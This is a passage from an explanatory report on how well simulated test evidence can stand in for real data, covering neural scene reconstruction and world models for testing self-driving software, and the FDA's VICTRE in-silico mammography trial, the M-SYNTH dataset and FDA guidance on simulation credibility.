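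Stable Diffusion did worst, and cars in its pictures sometimes changed colour or shape from one frame to the next. It still mostly scored higher than the other two techniques on the standard measures of consistency between frames, because these compare pixels and many pixels stayed the same. For testing, it has the advantage that engineers can add or move vehicles, whereas plain splatting is tied to the recorded scene. The result is weak evidence about newer world models, which learn from video and so from how scenes change over time.

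The experiment was also small, with one street, one network, three runs per condition and no moving traffic. The simulated car drove at 10 km/h. Even with splatting, its path in sunshine was up to 3.6 metres from the real one by the Fréchet distance, about the width of a lane, so the matching verdicts may depend on how much room for error the street left.

### When a learned simulator judges a learned driver

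If a company trains its driving software and its world model on recordings from the same fleet, both are trained on few examples of anything rare in those recordings. Suppose one in every 50,000 recorded pedestrians is kneeling beside a car to change a tyre. The driving software may detect these people badly because it was trained on so few. If the world model generates them at the same rate, a test with 10,000 generated pedestrians has about an 82 per cent chance of including none. The software could then pass without being tested on kneeling pedestrians.

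Engineers can ask the model for kneeling people if they think of them, but it has only a few examples to work from. Pre-training on general video helps. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection, so it may produce situations that Waymo's fleet never recorded. Its lidar output still depends on further training for Waymo's sensors.

Embeddings can link the generator more closely to the driving model under test. *GAIA-2* can generate scenes from embeddings produced by a company's own driving model. If that model ignores pushchairs, for example, its embeddings may omit them, and so may the generated scenes. The test would then lack the objects that could expose the fault. Training the driving model on generated scenes adds another risk, because the model may learn to rely on regularities that exist only in those scenes.

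Developers can answer the objection by testing on pairs of real and simulated drives that they kept out of training for both networks. This is hard for neural reconstruction, because the scene is built from the recording itself. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* held back single images but reconstructed the scene from the rest of the same sequence, which included views close to the missing ones. A stricter test would be to drive a road once in each lane, rebuild it from one recording, and compare the simulated view from the other lane with the real recording. For a world model, engineers could hold back whole cities or a whole winter, as Bougacha and colleagues held back whole airports.

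Physical constraints can also protect against faulty scenes. *Real2Sim* (2026), for example, is a physics-driven form of Gaussian splatting whose scenes engineers can edit. Software can also reject a generated scene in which a car changes length or a pedestrian vanishes in the open. Such checks catch impossible scenes but not incomplete ones, since a scene that is missing a child on the pavement can still be physically possible. They also need a detector to find the objects. If it finds no pedestrian where the engineer asked for one, somebody has to look at the image to see whether the generator left the person out or the detector missed them.

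Developers can also treat several generators like several simulators and accept a pass only if the car passes in all of them, for example with both splatting and a world model. This rule can be too strict. In Jannussi's results, the real car completed every run in sunshine, but a rule that required it to pass with splatting, NeRF and Stable Diffusion would have failed it. Generators built on the same pre-trained video model may also share its omissions, so an assessor should ask what each one was trained on.

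Of these replies, only testing on pairs kept out of training measures the error directly. But nobody can stage a real counterpart for most of the rare scenes that make world models attractive.

### What a certificate for simulator software covers

Some simulators have safety certificates. aiMotive, a Hungarian company now owned by the car maker Stellantis, sells one called aiSim. In April 2020, the company announced that the testing organisation TÜV Nord had certified aiSim to tool confidence level 3 under ISO 26262, and called this the highest level of tool confidence (AImotive, 2020). The name is misleading, because ISO 26262 assigns level 3 to tools whose errors are least likely to be caught by other steps, and which therefore need the most thorough qualification. The level does not measure how realistic the simulator is.

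The certificate for the next generation, aiSim 5, refers to ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four safety integrity levels. aiMotive (2024) says the certificate emphasises the simulator's physics-based aspects, complete determinism and development process, and covers 33 uses in scenario-based testing. Determinism means that the same test gives the same result, bit for bit, which prevents flaky tests and lets an assessor repeat any run exactly.

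Determinism does not correct errors in the simulator's model, and the announcement does not give a measured difference between simulated and real sensor data. The certificate is evidence that a competent team built the software carefully for the listed uses, and a customer can use it to avoid qualifying the software again. The customer still has to validate the simulator against real measurements for its own cameras, roads and claims.

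The distinction between certifying simulation software and qualifying a test environment matters more now that neural networks supply the scenes. aiMotive (2026) describes a project with the perception company STRADVISION that turned Korean road recordings into Gaussian-splatting scenes. It calls the technology "ISO 26262-certified neural simulation" and describes the synthetic data as indistinguishable from the original footage, but gives no measurement to support the claim about the data. The 2024 certification announcement did not mention reconstructed scenes, so a customer should ask whether the certificate covers them. Even if it does, each new recording produces a new scene with its own missing surfaces and misplaced objects, and a software certificate cannot show that the scene is accurate. ISO/PAS 34506, which qualifies the assembled test environment, comes closer to what a customer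 needs.

### Halos SAFE

NVIDIA's Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation), presented in Berlin in October 2026, is an attempt to organise all such evidence for one safety case. It combines simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of vehicles in service. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that the framework is not itself a certification and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

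*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) describes what appears to be the same framework under an earlier name. It gives each safety requirement a numerical target. For example, in 20,000 hours, a car that assists its driver at junctions may cause at most one serious conflict that people could not generally control. By the 3/n rule, showing that the car meets this target takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. Developers collect recordings with the mix of roads and conditions that customers will meet, pick out the junctions, and run the software on them in simulation.

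The framework offers several simulators, and developers choose one to suit the claim. To test for unnecessary emergency braking, they can replay recorded sensor data in an open loop, because a false trigger is itself evidence of the fault. Tests at junctions need a closed loop, for which NVIDIA uses NuRec, its neural reconstruction software. Engineers can change the car's speed, delay a crossing vehicle or insert one that blocks the view. They can also add rain, snow or smoke with Cosmos Transfer, another NVIDIA product.

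To measure realism, Topan and colleagues recommend rerunning a recorded drive in simulation with the same vehicle build and software. Any difference from what happened on the road counts as part of the reality gap. Developers repeat the check as the simulator and the driving software change, and include the results in the safety argument for each claim. The routine is sound, but it measures the gap only on the recorded drive. If engineers delay a crossing vehicle by a second, there is no real drive to compare with the simulation, and the gap may be larger. Topan and colleagues accept that the safety argument must address the realism of such altered scenes separately.

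The review of results can also miss errors in the generated scenes. The framework's automated analysers flag possible failures liberally, and people then separate the real ones from the false alarms. A run in which the generated scene lost a pedestrian looks like an uneventful drive, so the analysers would not flag it and no reviewer would see it. A developer could guard against this by also checking a random sample of the passed runs against the original recordings.

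Once engineers have fixed every failure found in the 60,000 hours of recordings, a second run on the same hours without failures is weaker evidence, because they tuned the software to those drives. Topan and colleagues warn against this problem, called overfitting, in which software does well only on familiar data. Using new recordings for each release would be the clearest protection, but it would be expensive.

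The framework follows the UN rules on driver assistance and automated driving for assessing the tools' credibility. This goes well beyond a software certificate, because the rules require simulated results to be compared with results from the road. As under the UN rules, the developer decides how closely the two must agree.

NVIDIA has an interest in the answer, because it sells the reconstruction software, the scene generator and the computers in the car. TÜV Rheinland has assessed the safety planning for NVIDIA's highly automated driving system, including its verification and validation strategy, but a review of plans does not test the simulators' accuracy. In October 2026, Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European projects using NVIDIA's driving platform was yet a full commercial service, and that most still needed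 regulatory approval. Authorities reviewing those applications will have an early opportunity to ask for the paired drives behind a reconstructed or generated scene.

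## Synthetic mammograms and the FDA

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices may go on sale, have built a simulator that generates virtual breasts, simulates X-ray images of them and tests whether a program can detect tumours in the images. They used it to repeat a finished clinical trial in software, then compared the results with those of the original trial.

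A mammogram is a flat X-ray image of a compressed breast. Tumours and glandular tissue both look pale in it, so tissue above or below a tumour can hide it. Digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from many angles and combines them into thin slices, which reduces the overlap. To compare the two methods fairly, a manufacturer has to image the same women both ways, which exposes them to radiation twice.

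### A clinical trial repeated in software

*Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation (VICTRE), which imitates a trial that supported using tomosynthesis instead of ordinary mammography on a Siemens machine. The real trial took about four years and involved 326 women and 31 radiologists. VICTRE had 2,986 virtual women and 30 computational readers.

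The simulation ran in five stages:

1. A program generated fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments at random inside a breast-shaped volume, with a resolution of 0.05 millimetres.
2. Engineering software compressed each breast to a thickness of 3.5 to 6 centimetres, as a mammography machine does.
3. The team inserted lesions into about two thirds of the breasts. They were either spiculated masses (tumours with spiky edges) about 5 millimetres across or clusters of five calcium specks, each less than 0.2 millimetres wide.
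4. A second program followed a very large number of simulated X-rays through each breast to the detector, using random numbers and the known physics to decide what happened to each ray.
5. The computational readers, statistical programs trained on different samples of the images, gave each case a score for how likely it was to contain a lesion.

Both trials measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a lesion than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

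| Lesions | Mammography, simulated | Tomosynthesis, simulated | Gain, simulated | Mammography, real | Tomosynthesis, real | Gain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
| Masses | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Calcium specks | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

Overall, the simulated gain from tomosynthesis was 0.016 larger than the real one. The standard error of that difference is about 0.018, so it could easily be due to chance. Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would have reached a similar decision from the simulated trial.

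### Where the two trials disagreed

For calcium specks, tomosynthesis was better in the simulated trial and worse in the real one. The real result is imprecise because the women had only 29 such lesions, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.016. The real trial does not establish that tomosynthesis is worse at finding specks, but the simulated gain of 0.027 lies outside the interval. Badano and colleagues call the results consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with specks in both trials, but this is weak agreement when the results for specks have opposite signs.

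They suggest several causes. Virtual women do not move, so tiny specks may look sharper than in real images. The real trial also counted any lesion containing some calcium, and it used two views of each breast, while VICTRE used one. On ordinary mammograms, the computational readers did much better on specks than on masses, while the radiologists did worse on specks, which also suggests that the simulated specks were too easy to detect.

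The programs that read the images also had an easier task than radiologists, who have to search the whole breast and can overlook something. Each program knew exactly where a lesion would be if there was one. VICTRE also used only one shape of mass and one pattern of specks, and left out distorted tissue and asymmetries between the breasts, which made up 15 per cent of the lesions in the real trial.

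Some of the agreement comes from calibration. In pilot runs, the team adjusted the lesions until the readers' scores on ordinary mammograms were comparable to published values, so those scores are not an independent test of the simulator. To prevent bias, the team did not analyse tomosynthesis results while developing the models. The gain from tomosynthesis was therefore a prediction, and it is the strongest result in the study. But the simulated score for mammography was 0.083 higher than the real one, an error larger than the gain. VICTRE is therefore stronger evidence about which machine is better than about how many tumours either would miss.

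The comparison also covers a single decision, which favoured the new machine. A simulator that made every new machine look better would have passed the same test. Using the simulator to repeat a trial in which the new machine was no better would be a harder test.

If further comparisons succeed, the savings could be large. Badano and colleagues estimate that VICTRE needed a third of the resources of the real trial and took 1.75 years, with about two weeks of computing for the main run. They propose using simulated trials to complement clinical trials and make them smaller, not to replace them. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* mentions a real trial with more than 100,000 patients to compare the same two technologies.

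### Testing a learned detector on known tumours

VICTRE compared two X-ray machines. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues used VICTRE's software for an open-loop test of a neural network that detects masses (*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, 2023).

Their data set, M-SYNTH, contains 1,200 virtual breasts, 300 in each of four density classes. Half of the breasts have one mass. The team varied the mass's radius (5, 7 or 9 millimetres), its density (1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue) and the X-ray dose (20 to 100 per cent of the recommended dose). This gives 44,914 images, about 37 per breast, so they are far from independent.

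A hospital could not collect such data. Doctors cannot ethically X-ray one woman at five doses to test software, and nobody can enlarge her tumour from 5 to 9 millimetres while keeping everything else the same. The team also knows exactly where each mass is because the software places it, whereas patient records usually lack that information.

The network found larger and denser masses more easily. It did worst in the densest breasts and best in fatty ones in most comparisons, as radiologists do. It also did worse when tested on a breast density it was not trained on.

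Sizikova and colleagues report in their summary that performance fell at lower doses and was highest somewhat below the recommended dose, but in their results section they report that dose made little difference. One possible reason for a small effect is that the network received images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a mammogram to that size averages many pixels together, which removes much of the noise that a low dose adds. A detector that works at full resolution might be more sensitive to dose.

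The effects of breast density and breast size cannot be separated in these results, because the team gave each density class its own breast size, as in the real population, and the densest breasts are also the smallest. Each test set also had only 50 images. If half of them contain a mass, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.12, so small differences between two conditions may be due to chance.

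### How far M-SYNTH matches real mammograms

The team also trained a network on 410 real mammograms from INBreast, a Portuguese collection, and tested it on M-SYNTH. It generally scored lower but showed similar trends. This suggests that the synthetic images contain features that a network learns from real ones. The result is weaker evidence that the trends would hold for patients, because both networks were tested on the same synthetic images, and a small, faint mass is hard for almost any detector to find. To check the trends directly, researchers would have to test a detector on real mammograms grouped by breast density and lesion size.

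Sizikova and colleagues also compared pixel brightness in the real and synthetic mammograms using five statistics, including the average and the spread. They found a reasonably good match, especially when they combined all four density classes. These statistics don't depend on where the pixels are, so randomly shuffling a mammogram's pixels would leave them unchanged.

Other researchers have made stricter comparisons. *In Silico Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Dataset for the Comparative Analysis*, which used the VICTRE software to make tomosynthesis images, cites studies that also compared contrast and texture with real images and judged the simulated ones sufficiently realistic. Texture depends on how the pixels are arranged, but even a good match in texture shows only that the images look alike, not that a detector misses the same kinds of tumour in simulated and real images.

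The team presents M-SYNTH as a way to compare a detector's performance across conditions, but warns that the results may not indicate real-world performance or trends. A developer could use it to find that a detector performs poorly on small masses in dense breasts, then collect real cases of that kind to measure how poorly.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

In November 2023 the FDA published *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which recommends how to judge whether a simulation is good enough to support a medical device. The guidance builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Its central idea is that developers should provide more evidence for a model when relying on it carries more risk.

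That risk has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence, such as laboratory tests or patient studies. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong decision could do to the patient, taking into account how likely the harm is. It depends on the question the developer is trying to answer, not on the quality of the model.

FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) presented the guidance in a webinar of the same title, using metal implants as examples. The table expands on two of these examples, with illustrative ratings.

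| | Cracking under repeated load | Heating in an MRI scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the implant crack under the worst load it is likely to meet? | Will the implant burn the tissue around it during a scan? |
| Role of the simulation | Supports laboratory tests that load real implants until they fail | Supplies the only estimate of heating inside a patient |
| Model influence | Low | High |
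| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Physical samples for validating the model | Several | Enough for a statistical analysis |

In the first example, an error in the simulation does limited damage, because a weak implant would probably crack in laboratory tests. The developer still has to check the code and compare the predicted stresses with measurements, but a few samples may be enough.

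A developer can check a simulation of implant heating without deliberately heating patients, by placing the implant in a laboratory model of the body, measuring the heating during a scan and comparing it with the simulation. Suppose the two differ by at most 0.5 °C and the safe limit is a rise of 4 °C. If the simulation predicts a worst-case rise of 2.5 °C, the 1.5 °C margin is three times the largest error. If it predicts 3.8 °C, the same validation is inadequate because the true rise could exceed the limit. The FDA recommends comparing predictions with safety thresholds in this way.

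The full procedure has nine steps. The developer states the question, describes the model's role and rates the risk. Then it plans the evidence, sets a target for how rigorous each piece must be and explains why the plan should be sufficient. Finally, it carries out the plan, judges whether the results are good enough and writes a report. The FDA encourages developers to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out.

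As in the driving rules, there is no numerical threshold for how accurate a simulator must be, and the FDA decides case by case. The early discussion helps because the FDA can object to a target chosen for convenience before the developer knows whether its model meets it.

VICTRE's comparison with the real trial resembles population-based validation, one of eight types of credibility evidence the FDA recognises. In this type, developers compare a group of virtual patients with a group of real ones without matching individuals. Like any comparison of averages, it can miss individual errors that paired tests, such as those in the MRI example, would reveal.

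If VICTRE replaced a trial, the simulation would rank near the top for influence, because it would be the main evidence, and for consequence, because a poor machine could miss cancers. In FDA's transcript of the webinar (2024), a reviewer says that approving a device in the highest risk class on simulation alone is possible in theory, but "a hard road to travel". An easier route would be to combine simulated and real patients statistically. M-SYNTH would have much less influence if it were used to decide which patients to recruit for a real study, because the study would still measure the detector's performance.

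### The guidance does not cover machine learning

The 2023 guidance applies to models based on physics or other known mechanisms, but not to stand-alone statistical or machine-learning models. For hybrid models, the FDA recommends separating the two parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the mechanistic part, and consulting the agency early about the learned part.

The guidance covers the part of the M-SYNTH experiment that simulates X-rays passing through a breast, and the webinar slides list VICTRE as an example of a simulated clinical trial. The guidance does not cover the neural network that reads the images. It also would not cover a mammogram made by a generative network, because no physical model produced it.

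### Synthetic data in submissions for AI devices

FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, defines synthetic data as data created artificially, for example by statistical modelling or computer simulation. The definition therefore includes images from physics simulations and from generative networks. Under the draft, a developer that relies on such data should explain fully how it generated them and why they are fit for purpose.

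The draft's recommendation about synthetic data does not limit the share of data that can be synthetic or name a measure of realism. Other recommendations in the draft are harder to meet with simulated images. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the development data, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate for clinical validation. Because virtual breasts don't come from hospitals, the nearest equivalent of a site is the combination of anatomy program and simulated scanner, and M-SYNTH has one of each.

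Synthetic data may be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a device gives consistent results. A simulator can image the same breast many times, changing only the random noise. If a detector finds a mass in 60 of 100 such images, its output depends partly on noise, even if nobody knows how often it would miss that mass in a patient.

The draft also covers the public summary of a submission and includes an example with a model card, a short description of an AI model and its data. A developer could use the card to disclose what share of its training or test images was synthetic.

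The FDA has not yet finalised the draft. In October 2026 it named doing so among its top priorities for the coming 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final FDA guidance is not binding, and developers may use another approach that meets the law.

In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that contain generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper is not guidance, and that it proposes developers first test such a device without patients, then confirm its performance under real or clinically representative conditions. The discussion paper concerns AI inside the device, so it does not settle when a developer may use generated images as test evidence.

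### Physics or a generative network

Generative networks learn to imitate real mammograms. They are usually faster than a detailed physical simulation, and researchers have used their images as extra training data for breast-cancer detectors. As test data, these images have different weaknesses from those made by a physics-based simulator, as do the generated road scenes described earlier.

Suppose a rare type of tumour appears in one of every 50,000 mammograms. A developer with 200,000 real mammograms would have about four examples. A generative network trained on those mammograms might never produce such a tumour, or might produce near-copies of those four. With a physics-based simulator, engineers can insert the tumour into 1,000 virtual breasts if someone can describe its shape and how strongly it absorbs X-rays.

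If a detector then misses 100 of the 1,000 tumours, the miss rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of about 2 percentage points. That margin applies only to tumours like the one the engineers described. If real tumours of this type also distort the surrounding tissue, and the program leaves that out, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

Sizikova and colleagues describe another limitation of generative networks, which is that they learn only from what a scanner records, and every scanner loses some information. A mammogram, for example, projects the breast onto a flat image, so two layers of tissue could swap places and the image would look almost the same. A network trained only on mammograms has little information about depth, so it cannot reliably predict what tomosynthesis would show. VICTRE could compare the two methods because it started with a three-dimensional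 model of the breast and simulated both kinds of scan. Engineers can use the same approach to study a scanner that nobody has built yet.

Simulators and generative networks also differ in how reliable their labels are. In a simulator, a mass has a radius of 7 millimetres because an engineer set that value. A generative network could draw a smaller mass, or none, under the same label, just as a generated road scene can leave out a pedestrian. Someone with medical training would have to check the generated images, which reduces the saving.

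Generative networks have an advantage when developers don't know which features to model. Real mammograms contain scars, skin folds, and blur from patients who moved, and a network trained on them may reproduce these features without anyone specifying them. VICTRE did not model movement, which may have contributed to its wrong result for calcium specks.

A developer can check each source of error with different real data. To test the simulated scanner, engineers could build a physical copy of one of the digital breasts, X-ray it on the real machine and compare that image with the simulated one. This paired test would expose no patient to radiation. Checking the simulated anatomy and tumours requires images of real patients with a confirmed diagnosis. For a rare cancer, a developer may have to collect these from many hospitals over several years.
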